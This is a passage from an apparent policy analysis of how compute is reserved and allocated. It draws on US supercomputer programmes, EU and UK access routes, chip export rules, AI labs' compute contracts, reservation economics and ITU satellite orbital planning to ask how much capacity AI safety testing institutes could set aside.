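INCITE has far more good applicants than it can serve. According to OLCF (2026), the Oak Ridge centre, researchers asked for more than 141 million node-hours on three machines for 2026, and INCITE awarded about 69 million. Reviewers judged 88 percent of the 142 proposals worthy of time, but only 75 received any, so roughly 50 worthy projects got none. INCITE renewed 19 of the 20 multi-year projects that applied for renewal, but accepted only 46 percent of new proposals.

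Closing the director's discretionary pool would barely shorten that queue. Applicants asked for 2.2 times as much Frontier time as INCITE had to give. Had INCITE also received the director's 10 percent, its Frontier awards would have risen from 37 million node-hours to about 43 million, and applicants would still have asked for 1.9 times that amount. Some of the excess demand may be padding, because applicants know that the committee often cuts requests.

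INCITE reserves 10 percent of its time for researchers within ten years of their doctorate who have never led an INCITE project. In 2026 they received 16 percent, so the reserve worked as a minimum rather than a limit. Its effect is hard to judge because the committee considers these proposals separately, and nobody knows how many would have won in open competition.

### What users actually received

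The actual division of time on Frontier was very close to the plan. In its assessment of 2024, OLCF reports that INCITE received 61.8 percent of the time delivered, ALCC 28.1 percent and the discretionary programme 10.1 percent.

The division on Polaris, a smaller machine at Argonne, was quite different. Based on the hours reported by ALCF, the Argonne centre, INCITE received 62 percent of the time in 2024, ALCC 15 percent and discretionary projects 23 percent. The discretionary pool was more than twice its nominal size, and ALCC had half its usual share. The totals don't show whether ALCC projects left time unused or the centre planned the year that way.

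Projects often start slowly. Near the end of the first quarter of 2024, more than half of the projects at the department's Berkeley centre had used less than 8 percent of their yearly allocation, and more than 20 percent had used none, according to NERSC (2024). Some had probably planned to run later in the year. The centres take back part of the unused time, and ALCC is doing so twice in its current year under DOE's *Allocation Reduction Information*.

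They also let busy projects exceed their allocations. On Frontier, INCITE projects had used 112 percent of their 2024 allocation by the end of January 2025. In October 2024, OLCF had suspended its usual penalties for projects that were less than 25 percent over their allocations, and it gave an extra month to projects that were ending.

Oak Ridge went further with Summit, the machine it used before Frontier. It had planned to retire Summit at the end of 2023, so no one had been allocated time on it for 2024. When the centre decided to keep the machine for another year, it ran a special competition, and projects were running about four months after applications opened. It deliberately promised more time than it expected to have. Users got 111 percent of what they had been promised, and 27 percent of the available node-hours still went unused.

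A testing institute could plausibly overbook routine work in the same way, since some of it will always start late. Overbooking urgent tests would be riskier, because an institute with 30 days of access to a model has much less time to catch up than Summit's users, who had most of a year.

### Quick requests in Europe and Britain

The European Union divides its public supercomputers among countries before dividing them among users. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys the machines with member states, controls 35 to 50 percent of each machine's capacity, according to PRACE, a European supercomputing partnership. The countries that host the machines control the rest.

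EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) allows up to 30 percent of the EU's share of computing time to go to AI work by companies and up to 25 percent to AI in science. That is at most 15 percent and 12.5 percent of a whole machine's time. Both figures are ceilings, so neither group is guaranteed a minimum.

EuroHPC JU's governing board has also given half of the resources it keeps for strategic uses to Destination Earth, an EU project to build a detailed digital model of the planet. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* lists a further decision, from October 2026, on the project's access in 2027 and 2028. Two-year blocks give the project some certainty and let the board reconsider before the machines have changed much.

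For smaller requests, Europe and Britain offer much faster application routes than INCITE. EuroHPC JU's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025) gives the European limits below, and Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* gives the British ones for the UK AI Research Resource, a pair of national AI supercomputers. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip.

| Route | Largest award, in GPU-hours | Longest period | Chips running nonstop | Decision |
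|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Playground | 5,000 | 3 months | 2 | 2 working days |
| EU Fast Lane | 50,000 | 3 months | 23 | 4 working days |
| EU Large Scale | 2,400,000 | 12 months | 274 | 2 weeks after a cut-off date |
| UK Gateway | 10,000 | 3 months | 5 | Rolling |
| UK Rapid Access | 20,000 | 3 months | 9 | Rolling |
| UK AI Open Access | 1,400,000 | 12 months | 160 | Fixed deadlines |

The quickest awards are tiny by a frontier lab's standards, which is probably why officials can approve them so fast. If a decision made in four days turns out badly, the EU loses at most three months' use of 23 chips. Its older routes for large scientific projects require peer review, which takes four to six months.

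Britain awards medium-sized amounts of computing time in stages. The Innovator route offers 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months, according to the OECD. UKRI, the government's research funder, expects applicants to have used a Gateway award already. If they haven't, it treats the first month as a trial and releases the full amount only after they show that their plan works. This resembles the staged funding that Roberts and Weitzman modelled for research.

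These figures describe the routes as officials designed them, and real waits could be longer. The available results for EuroHPC are also mostly award totals. Wood (2025) reports that EuroHPC had awarded about 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects since December 2021. But users can leave a large part of an award unused, as the American centres found.

### Compute for AI safety

None of the British or European routes above reserves hours for AI safety. The EU's science track stresses "ethical artificial intelligence", which may help a safety project win time. Britain's AI Open Access call, which closed in July 2026, gave priority to fields such as fusion, medical research and materials.

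When the British government set up its AI testing institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023, it separately promised the institute priority access to the AI Research Resource. Priority is more flexible than a reserve because other users can use the chips until the institute needs them. But it only works if the operator is willing to delay or interrupt those users, and projects with a three-month award will object.

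The United States steered some compute towards safety through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot that the National Science Foundation launched in January 2024. Federal agencies and companies contribute the computing time, so the size of the pool depends on what they choose to offer. The first call for research projects gave priority to safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but the pilot later supported a much wider range of subjects. A priority like this is easy to change as needs change, which also makes it hard for a safety team to plan around.

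A public machine may be useless for some tests even when the director has node-hours left. Berrill and colleagues describe rules that forbid users of Frontier and Aurora from bringing in classified information or information about developing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. An institute that wanted to check whether a model could help someone make a pathogen would need a different machine.

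### How large should the open pool be?

The US centres have shown that they can run a pool of 10 percent and keep it in use, but this is little evidence about whether 10 percent is the right amount. Nobody has published how many urgent requests directors had to refuse, or compared the results of a 10 percent pool with what a 20 percent pool would have produced.

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best test so far of how these divisions handle unexpected demand. In 2021 Oak Ridge divided time on its Summit supercomputer roughly 60/20/20 among INCITE, ALCC and the discretionary programme. The two smaller programmes together gave more than a million node-hours to a consortium of COVID-19 researchers. Judging by its 2024 figures, Summit could deliver about 40 million node-hours a year, so the consortium received around 2.5 percent of a year's capacity. A 10 percent pool could have covered this if the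 director hadn't already promised most of it to others.

That condition matters a great deal because directors already use much of the discretionary time to help teams prepare INCITE proposals and to support the laboratories' partners. On Frontier, the average discretionary award in 2024 was about 28,800 node-hours, but some were 500,000 or more.

A fully committed pool can free up time for an emergency faster if its awards are shorter. Suppose Frontier's director has promised the whole 10 percent, the awards end at evenly spaced times, and an emergency needs a million node-hours within three months. Frontier can deliver about 7 million node-hours a month, so the pool's share is about 700,000. If awards last a year, a twelfth of the pool comes free at the start of each month, which frees only about 350,000 node-hours over the three months. If awards last three months, a third of the pool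 comes free each month, which frees almost 1.4 million.

With one-year awards, the pool would have to be almost 30 percent of the machine to meet the same need. A centre that expects emergencies may therefore gain more from keeping its discretionary awards short than from enlarging the pool. The European and British quick routes already limit awards to three months, but users whose work takes longer have to reapply or compete for a larger award.

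None of this gives a percentage that a testing institute could copy. A supercomputing centre that refuses a good project usually delays some science by a year, whereas an institute that refuses an urgent test may let a dangerous model through. By the newsvendor rule, the institute should keep a larger share of its capacity free than a supercomputing centre.

### Fixing the shares of countries

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a plan to divide advanced AI chips among most of the world's countries through 2027. Most people called it the AI diffusion rule.

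The rule put few limits on 18 close allies, such as Britain, Japan and Germany. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely shut out. The rule capped most other countries at 790 million units each of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the precision of its arithmetic. That allowed each country about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips over three years, or about 22,000 of the newer B200.

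A country could receive more chips than its cap allowed in several ways. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, didn't count towards the cap. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its cap. Companies that met strict security standards could apply for a separate allowance, which rose in steps to about 320,000 H100s per country by the end of 2027. American cloud companies could instead qualify for limits set as shares of their total AI compute. They could put up to 7 percent in any one capped country, as long as they kept at least half in the United States.

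The rule thus limited capped countries to a fixed quantity of chips and American cloud companies to a fixed share of their own chips, so only the companies' limits would have risen as the industry grew. If a cloud company owned the equivalent of a million H100s and then tripled its fleet, the most it could place in one capped country would rise from 70,000 chips to 210,000, while the country's own cap stayed at 50,000. A capped country that wanted more compute would have depended increasingly on American companies, which was probably part of the purpose.

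The main argument for fixing the numbers so far ahead was predictability. Before the rule, buyers in some countries had to apply for a licence for each large order and might wait months for an answer. The White House said the new system would streamline licensing and give partner countries clarity. That would have helped companies planning data centres, which have long lead times.

Both buyers and sellers objected to the rule. Nvidia said it would harm innovation and weaken American leadership. The European Commission complained that it capped some EU members and not others, although they belong to a single market. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that capped countries would lose confidence in American supply and turn to China. His point weakens the argument from predictability, because a buyer who knows how few chips it will be allowed in 2027 has good reason to look for another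 supplier now.

Companies were to start complying with most of the rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Because nobody enforced the caps, there is no evidence on whether they were the right size or would have slowed the spread of chips to China.

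The department promised a replacement rule and meanwhile negotiated with countries individually. In November 2025 it authorized sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Even if a GB300 counted for no more than a B200, each company's allowance would be about 1.6 times the old rule's basic three-year cap for an entire country.

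For China, the department returned to setting the limit as a share. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 chip case by case, on the condition that shipments of a chip to China stay below half of what its maker has shipped to American customers. Officials therefore don't have to guess how many chips the industry will make.

Separate deals let the government respond to each country's circumstances and to new chips, but buyers in other countries can't tell from them what they will be allowed to buy. The diffusion rule gave buyers that information three years ahead, but it lasted only four months. A shorter promise that the next administration had reason to keep would have better protected a company that had planned a data centre around the rule's caps.

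## What do long contracts for compute lock in?

AI labs' contracts for compute can last for decades. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of that by the end of September 2027, and some payments run to 2045. Many of these contracts also tie it to a site or a type of chip.

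### Ways to buy compute

The longer a buyer commits, the less it usually pays per hour and the more it pays for hours it doesn't use.

| Form of purchase | Cost of idle time | Main risk to access | Safety work it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned chips | Lost value as the chips age | Delays before the chips arrive | Constant work, or work too sensitive for a shared building |
| Multi-year lease with a minimum payment | The minimum payment | The supplier delivers late or defaults | Monitoring, and tests that run all year |
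| Block reserved for set dates | The price of the block | The block ends before the test does | A test with a firm date |
| On-demand rental | Nothing | The provider has no chips free | Occasional tests |
| Cheap capacity the provider can withdraw | Nothing | The provider takes the chips back | Many short runs |

Capacity that the provider can withdraw is a poor choice for long runs that can't save their progress. Suppose it costs 30 percent of the on-demand price, the provider has a 10 percent chance of taking the chips back in any hour, and an interrupted run has to start over. A ten-hour run then takes about 19 hours on average and costs 44 percent less than it would on demand. A 30-hour run takes about 226 hours and costs more than twice as much as it would on demand. If the team can save its progress every hour, the 30-hour run takes about 33 hours.

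Large compute contracts often combine features of several contract types. Anthropic must spend a minimum amount with Google by July 2033 or pay the difference, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Anthropic therefore bears the risk of needing less of Google's compute than it expected. Nscale, a smaller provider, bills Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, Tom's Hardware reports. This leaves Nscale with more of the risk of building late.

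### When a reservation pays

Suppose a reserved chip costs 60 percent of the on-demand price per hour. With a reservation, the buyer pays for every hour, whether or not it uses the chip. On demand, it pays only for the hours it uses. The reservation is therefore cheaper only if the buyer uses the chip more than 60 percent of the time.

An institute should apply this rule to each group of chips separately, because deciding by average use across all of them can cost more. Suppose it needs 50 chips all year and another 100 for four months of testing. If a chip costs 1 unit a year on demand and 0.6 units reserved, renting everything on demand costs about 83 units and reserving all 150 chips costs 90. Reserving the 50 chips it always uses and renting the other 100 on demand costs about 63.

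The break-even point falls if on-demand chips may not be available. Suppose the institute has a 10 percent chance of finding none when it needs them, and each missed hour of testing does as much harm as losing five times the hourly on-demand price. Counting that harm, relying on on-demand chips costs an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 times the on-demand price for each hour needed, so reserving a chip is better if the institute uses it more than 43 percent of the time.

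### Reserving without a forecast

A buyer that can't predict its use at all can still limit how much it overpays. *To Reserve or Not to Reserve* (Wang, Li and Liang, 2013) studies cloud customers who must choose between renting and reserving as their needs arise.

Suppose a chip costs 1 unit a day on demand, or 60 units for a 100-day reservation. Under one rule, a customer rents on demand until it has spent 60 units within the past 100 days, then reserves. In the worst case, it stops needing the chip right after reserving and has spent 120 units, when it would have spent 60 with perfect foresight. A customer following this rule never spends more than twice what it would have with perfect foresight.

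If a reservation costs 60 units, making it before or after spending reaches 60 raises the worst-case cost relative to the best possible cost. A customer who reserves after spending 30 can end up paying 90 for work that would have cost only 30, three times the best possible cost. A customer who reserves after spending 90 can end up paying 150 instead of 60, or 2.5 times the best possible cost.

Some providers charge a smaller fee in advance and a reduced rate for each hour of use. If α is the fraction of the on-demand price that the customer still pays after reserving, the rule costs at most

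2 − α

times the best possible amount. For example, suppose the fee is 45 units and each day of use then costs 0.25. The break-even point is still 60 days, because 45 + 0.25 × 60 = 60. In the worst case the customer pays 60 + 45 = 105 units instead of 60, or 1.75 times as much.

The customer can improve its guarantee by choosing the moment to reserve partly at random, because demand is then less likely to end just after it buys. With the right probabilities, its average cost is at most

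e / (e − 1 + α)

times the best possible amount, where e is about 2.718. That is 1.58 times if use is free after the fee and 1.38 times in the 0.25 example. No rule that works without knowing the future can guarantee better. But this is an average, and a customer whose random draw tells it to reserve very early can still overpay by much more than double.

The guarantees assume that the customer can always rent on demand at a constant price, which is a poor assumption for AI chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it said "costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If it cost at least 13 percent more, the premium was at least as large as Anthropic's $567 million operating loss for the quarter.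 The company also attributed the loss to $2.0 billion of charges for a donation programme.

### Money owed whether or not the chips are busy

Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times the $1.39 billion it spent in the same quarter of 2025, according to the registration statement that Gan cites. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, grew even faster, from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by mid-2026, Tom's Hardware reports.

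Most of this spending is hard to avoid. CNA reports that about 80 percent of the $518 billion in an earlier draft of the filing was non-cancelable or due regardless of use. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts the amount with conditions or termination rights at $213.8 billion, or 24 percent of the total in early November.

The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. That may be manageable for a company whose revenue grew about 12-fold in a year, but it leaves less room to adjust if growth stops. Suppose a lab has revenue of 100, owes 70 for compute and spends 30 on everything else, including its safety staff. If revenue falls by 10, it has to borrow or cut the other spending by a third.

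The same fall in demand would make safety compute cheaper, because the lab has to pay for its chips even if they sit idle, and giving idle ones to safety researchers costs very little extra. The lab could have plenty of chips for safety work while struggling to pay the researchers. But it might prefer to use those chips to train a better model and win back customers.

Long contracts also don't by themselves reserve any compute for safety. Anthropic plans its shared pool of compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to the filing Gan quotes. That makes it easy to move chips to an urgent test. But a safety team has no claim on any particular contract, so how much compute it gets still depends on how managers divide the pool.

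Even a contract that Anthropic can leave has risks, because the supplier can leave too. Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and from early 2027 either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move off this capacity would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. SpaceXAI also develops competing models, so it might want the chips back when Anthropic most needs them.

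### OpenAI's targets and contracts

OpenAI has changed its spending plans several times within a year. In November 2025, its chief executive was defending commitments of $1.4 trillion through 2030. By February 2026, the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Massively Cuts Spending Plan as Reality Closes in*. The target reportedly rose to $750 billion in July (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). An investor presentation that month put the figure at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

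A new target doesn't by itself change a signed contract. *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), an article on a German investor site, counts more than $730 billion in OpenAI's promises to cloud and chip companies, including about $300 billion to Oracle, $250 billion to Microsoft and $138 billion to Amazon. Many of the figures are upper limits, so OpenAI may not owe the full amount. According to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), OpenAI also hasn't published a filing like Anthropic's, and most of its contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms.

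At its full value, the Oracle contract would average $60 billion a year over about five years from 2027. OpenAI's revenue is running at about $50 billion a year, almost 20 percent below plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the German article. In November, Oracle said the contract was fully funded (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). That statement followed Oracle's own fundraising, so it is better evidence that Oracle can build the data centres than that OpenAI can pay to use them.

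If OpenAI can't pay Oracle, it may be able to renegotiate, because the contract could make up about 45 percent of Oracle's order backlog and Oracle would struggle to find another customer that large. Other companies have already reduced their exposure to OpenAI. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that Nvidia cut a proposed financial guarantee for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion.

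Anthropic's commitments, by contrast, kept growing this autumn. Its minimum commitment to Microsoft rose from $31.4 billion in the draft that Reuters saw in September to $44.9 billion in the October filing. The maximum value of the SpaceXAI deal rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion over the same period. A testing institute that forecast its workload from either lab's announced spending would have had to revise the forecast several times in 2026.

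### Place and power

Sites and power supplies can take longer to arrange than chips and stay useful longer. An engineering professor quoted in Tangermann's *OpenAI's Obsession With Data Centers Is Running Into Trouble* estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre could take three to ten years to build. Anthropic's agreements last one to 20 years, according to UA.News, while its equipment leases with Broadcom last five years. A site with a 20-year agreement could therefore house four successive sets of chips on five-year leases.

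Power commitments can also tie a lab to a particular fuel. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had agreed to $3.4 billion of commitments for gas-fired generators, though Reuters couldn't verify this. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic has also promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres. It can't take those upgrades with it if it moves.

In a newer programme called Anthropic Direct, partners provide the land, power and daily operations, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. Anthropic has signed five-year leases worth $125.2 billion this way. If it doesn't renew a lease, the partner has to find another use for the site.

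A site contract rarely prevents a lab from switching from training to testing, since both can use the same electricity. The contract matters more when a test has special security requirements. ServerNews' *Microsoft выходит из соглашения с Oracle по аренде вычислительных мощностей* reports that a $3 billion deal between Oracle and Microsoft collapsed in June 2026 because Oracle's cloud lacked the security arrangements that the US government requires for its data. Oracle disputes the report. A government testing institute could have the same problem if it rented cheap chips before checking whether it could put sensitive material on them.

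Late changes to a site can also cause delays. IREN, a cloud company, postponed some deliveries after Microsoft asked for a different network design, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft is winding down Oracle deal to rent AI cloud capacity*. IREN moved its target from the end of the year to January and warned that the date might slip to late February. An institute with 30 days of access to a model couldn't complete its tests if its compute arrived that late.

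### Types of chip

Anthropic warns in its filing that the hardware it leases may not match its later needs. This has already happened to Microsoft on a smaller scale. Bloomberg reported in November that Microsoft had let a 2023 contract with Oracle lapse because the older Nvidia chips no longer met its needs.

Old chips may still be valuable to someone else. Oracle says that customers who recently renewed contracts for four-year-old hardware paid 20 percent more than they had originally. Oracle has an interest in saying so, and the figure excludes customers who left. But the two reports can both be true, because chips too slow for one company's newest model can still run another company's smaller ones.

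A buyer who expects on-demand prices to fall must expect to use a chip more for a long reservation to save money. Suppose an institute reserves a chip for three years at 60 percent of today's on-demand price, and the on-demand price then falls by 30 percent a year. If a year of constant use at today's on-demand price costs 1 unit, the reservation costs 1.8 units, while three years of constant use on demand would cost 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 = 2.19 units. The institute breaks even if it uses the chip 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent if prices stay flat. In the third year, the reserved chip costs more than renting on demand even if it is always busy. If on-demand prices instead rise by 20 percent a year, the break-even point falls to 49 percent.

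Safety teams can use many of the chips that labs buy for other purposes. Most tests run a finished model, so chips bought to serve customers usually suit them. A monitor can often run on the same kind of chip as the model it watches. Some tests train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, and this training may require the memory and fast connections of a training cluster. Interpretability researchers need to record what happens inside a model, and a system built only to serve answers quickly may not let them do this.

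Anthropic has software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it depends less on any one type. An outside evaluator may not have such software. If its tools run only on Nvidia chips, it can make little use of spare time on Google's chips until someone adapts the tools. Google's chips make up the largest part of Anthropic's commitments by value, and the SpaceXAI deal, which is for Nvidia chips, is among the easiest to leave. If Anthropic cut capacity in a downturn, it might therefore give up the chips that this evaluator could use most easily.

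### What outside evaluators can afford

Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour on demand and $1.80 an hour with a one-year reservation. Reserving 100 chips for a year would cost about $1.6 million, a tenth of the US testing centre's $15 million budget. If the centre needed them only for three 30-day tests, about a quarter of the year, it could rent them on demand for about $650,000. If it needed 1,000 chips for a single 30-day test, renting them on demand would cost about $2.2 million, while reserving them for a year would cost more than its whole budget.

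An evaluator could instead book a block of chips for the dates of each test. But if a 30-day block is 20 percent cheaper than on-demand rental, the saving disappears if the developer hands over the model six or more days late. A contract that let the evaluator move the dates would be worth paying extra for, because the evaluator doesn't control when the model arrives.

The developer can also run the model on its own chips and let outside evaluators test it there. This saves the evaluators most of the cost and keeps the model's weights inside the company. But the evaluators then share a pool of chips with customers and capability research, so they need a firm commitment of compute as well as permission to test.

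Resale can make a reservation less risky for a small buyer. Amazon opened a marketplace for reserved server time in 2012, and SpaceXAI's deal with Anthropic shows that a developer can rent out its chips to a rival. If an institute reserves chips at 60 percent of the on-demand price and can sell idle hours for 30 percent, it breaks even with on-demand rental at 43 percent use instead of 60 percent. If buyers will pay only 10 percent, the break-even point rises to 56 percent. An institute that leases its chips also needs the provider's permission to resell, and it can't let strangers use machines that hold an unreleased model.

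## How have reservations for hypothetical future systems performed elsewhere?

Governments reserved places in orbit for satellites that nobody had designed long before AI labs leased unbuilt data centres. Most of these places were in the geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite circles at the same rate as the Earth turns and so stays above one spot. A dish on the ground can point at it without moving, and a few satellites can serve most of the planet. But satellites close together on the same frequencies interfere, so the number of useful positions is limited.

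The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies, originally allocated orbital positions for satellites on a first come, first served basis. A government tells the agency about a planned satellite network and negotiates with other governments whose networks it might interfere with. The government can then record the network in an international register, and later entrants must take it into account. Jung and Hwang (2014), in *A Review Essay on Legal Mechanisms for Orbital Slot Allocation*, argue that this effectively gives early users property rights, because they can keep others out and, in practice, sell their places.

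### A position for every country

Countries without satellites feared that the good positions would be gone by the time they could afford to launch. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries claimed sovereignty over the stretches of orbit above their territory. Almost everyone else rejected the claim, although Colombia's constitution still contains it, according to *Orbits and the ITU*, a chapter on space law. There was wider support for a more modest demand that the agency plan positions in advance and keep one for every country.

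The United States and other countries with satellites replied that many of these positions would sit empty for decades and that a plan would tie future satellites to the technology of the day. *Orbits and the ITU* cites the legal scholar Glen Robinson, who argued that a system without a plan would meet future needs better because it would keep more of the orbit free to hand out as needs arose. That is true only if early users leave enough room. Latecomers would always find a place if engineers learned to pack satellites more tightly every decade, but otherwise a country that waited could be shut out for good.

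Governments settled the matter at a conference held in two sessions, in 1985 and 1988. *ORB-88 adopts plans and regulatory provisions for geostationary satellites* (1988), the agency's account of the second session, describes a compromise in which each member country would receive one orbital position, with 800 megahertz of bandwidth, for a satellite serving its own territory. The plan took effect in March 1990 and was to last at least 20 years.

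The plan was less rigid than its opponents had feared. It fixed the amount of bandwidth and the purpose but set no launch date, and a country could choose its exact position later within a set arc. Existing satellite systems in these bands kept their place. The plan also covered only some of the frequencies used for this kind of service, and the rest stayed open to whoever applied first.

The delegates also postponed setting rules for some higher frequencies, around 18 to 20 and 27 to 30 gigahertz, until engineers had studied them further. Those frequencies later became important for satellite broadband. If the delegates had divided them among countries in 1988, they would have had to guess at equipment that barely existed.

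### What countries did with their positions

A country that wants to use its position must first convert this "allotment" into an "assignment", with an exact location and frequencies. According to the tables in ITU (2023), a status report to the agency's governing council, only ten of the roughly 175 countries with allotments had a conversion in force in at least one band by May 2023: Bulgaria, France, Israel, Mexico, Monaco, Norway, Romania, Spain, Sweden and the United States. Even a converted allotment may not have a working satellite.

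Few of these are countries the plan was meant to help. A poor country's main obstacle was often the cost of a satellite and a launch, which the plan did not reduce. Similarly, a testing institute would get little use from chips if it had no staff to run tests on them.

Countries that already had satellites did, however, borrow some of the unused frequencies. Any country can apply for an "additional system" in the planned bands, on top of its allotment, if it protects other countries' allotments or gets their agreement. In 2023, the agency's list for the higher of the two planned bands contained 126 networks, including converted allotments, older systems and additional ones. France and Russia, together with the two satellite organisations they file for, accounted for 47 of them.

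Between 2014 and 2017, ITU still received far more requests for networks in unplanned bands (4,252) than under this plan (309). This difference is weak evidence of which system is better, because the unplanned bands cover far more spectrum and many more types of satellite.

A country that converts its allotment into an assignment has eight years to bring its network into use, or the assignment lapses. ITU's *The Fixed-Satellite Service Plan (Appendix 30B)* (2020) explains that a lapsed assignment turns back into an allotment for the country's own territory, so a country that tries and fails to build a satellite still has its original reserve. An additional system that misses the deadline loses its place.

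### How the reserve wore away

Under the plan's rules, a country could lose much of its protection by not replying to notices about proposed networks. When a proposed network might interfere with an allotment, the affected government has four months to comment. If it doesn't, the applicant can ask the agency to send a reminder, and if the government doesn't reply within 30 more days, the agency treats it as having agreed.

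Under the plan, each country's signal should be 21 decibels, or about 126 times, stronger than all the interference combined. Most allotments are still near or above that level, but some are far below it. At the worst-affected point in Malawi, interference in the higher band would be about eight times as strong as the signal. According to the status report, 23 allotments in that band were damaged because silence counted as agreement, and ten of those belong to African countries. Malawi's allotment in the lower band is still well protected.

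A separate plan for broadcasting satellites had worse problems. Governments redrew it for Europe, Africa, Asia and Australasia in 2000, but additional networks then reduced its protection from interference, again largely because affected governments did not object. In 2000, all of Uganda's channels had more protection than the plan required. By 2023, the worst of them fell about 22 decibels short, so its signal was around 170 times too weak relative to the interference.

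In 2019 governments agreed to let countries with badly damaged broadcasting positions apply for new ones. Of the 55 countries the agency identified as eligible, 45 applied. By April 2023, after two years of negotiations with other governments, 41 of them had replacements on the agency's list. A reserve can thus be repaired, but governments took almost two decades to offer this remedy.

This is probably the most useful part of the satellite case for AI safety, because compute reserved for a future team has nobody to defend it either. The plan's rule for territory is stricter, since an applicant that wants its satellite to serve another country needs that country's explicit consent, and silence doesn't count. A lab could likewise require a named person to approve every loan from a safety reserve.

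The plan also divided the reserve equally among the countries that belonged to the agency in 1988, and set nothing aside for states that didn't yet exist. Countries that joined later had no allotment, and finding places for them became harder as the number of additional systems grew. Seven countries applied for an allotment after 2019, and all seven proposals conflicted with other countries' networks or allotments. In 2025, ITU reported that another seven, including Estonia and Timor-Leste, still had no allotment.

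### Did the plan freeze technology?

The critics were partly right about technology. The plan assumes ground antennas 5.5 metres wide in the lower band and 2.7 metres wide in the higher one, but many businesses and villages now use much smaller dishes. Governments updated the technical standards in 2007, yet the agency said in 2023 and again in 2025 that the plan's large antennas can't meet the demand for many new services.

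Governments loosened the plan slowly. In 2007 they rewrote many of the procedures. In 2019 they reduced the orbital distance within which neighbouring networks must be checked in detail, from 10 degrees to 7 on either side in the lower band and from 9 to 6 in the higher band. They also created a special procedure for countries that wanted to serve their own territory with a satellite that didn't fit their original allotment.

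These changes came 17 and 29 years after the plan took effect. That pace was tolerable because a geostationary satellite typically works for 15 years or more. The same pace would be useless for AI tests, which can become outdated in months.

Orbital positions also hold their value much better than compute when left unused. A position that a country left empty in 1990 was just as good in 2023, apart from any interference, and launches had become cheaper. Idle chips lose value every year, so the case for holding an orbital position for 30 years doesn't apply to holding chips for even three.

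### Paper satellites

The rest of the frequencies were open to the first applicant, but people still reserved them for hypothetical satellites. GlobaLex's *“Paper Satellites” and the Free Use of Outer Space* notes that governments could file for free until 1999. A filing could secure a place in the queue years before anyone had money for a satellite. The industry called networks that existed only in these filings "paper satellites".

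Tonga made the most famous claims to orbital positions. In 1990, when it had about 100,000 people and no satellites, it claimed 16 valuable positions that could link Asia and the Pacific. Existing operators objected that Tonga meant to rent them out, and it ended up with fewer. Tonga later helped put an ageing satellite at one of its positions. Via Satellite's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) reports that doubters could point to the satellite's age and call it a placeholder to stop the agency from taking the position away.

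Tonga's filings were part of a wider problem. In mid-2000 the agency was receiving about 42 requests a month to coordinate satellites, or around 500 a year, while the world launched about 75 satellites a year. Via Satellite (2001) concluded that most of the requests were not for real satellites, and estimated that close to 400 of the 448 satellites listed as entering service around 2004 existed only on paper. One real satellite can require several filings, so the number of requests alone overstates the abuse.

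Because of this, a company with a satellite under construction had to wait behind others that might never build anything. Via Satellite's *Regulatory Review* (2000) put the coordination delay at three years. The agency had warned governments that the problem would become "intractable" without urgent action.

Many of the filers were not trying to cheat. An operator that needed one position couldn't know which negotiations would succeed, so it made sense to file for several and drop the rest later. *Orbits and the ITU* says that some lawyers distinguish this temporary over-filing from deliberate abuse, but that the two are hard to tell apart. The agency would have had to judge each applicant's intentions years before a launch.

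In *Paralysis by Phantom*, Lyall (1996) discussed two remedies, a filing fee and a duty on governments to check that proposals were genuine. The agency eventually used both. By 2017, its fees ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of euros. But a filing with a 1 percent chance of leading to a position worth €10 million would be worth €100,000 on average, so a €20,000 fee would be unlikely to deter the applicant. Such a fee helps pay for processing filings but does little to shorten the queue.

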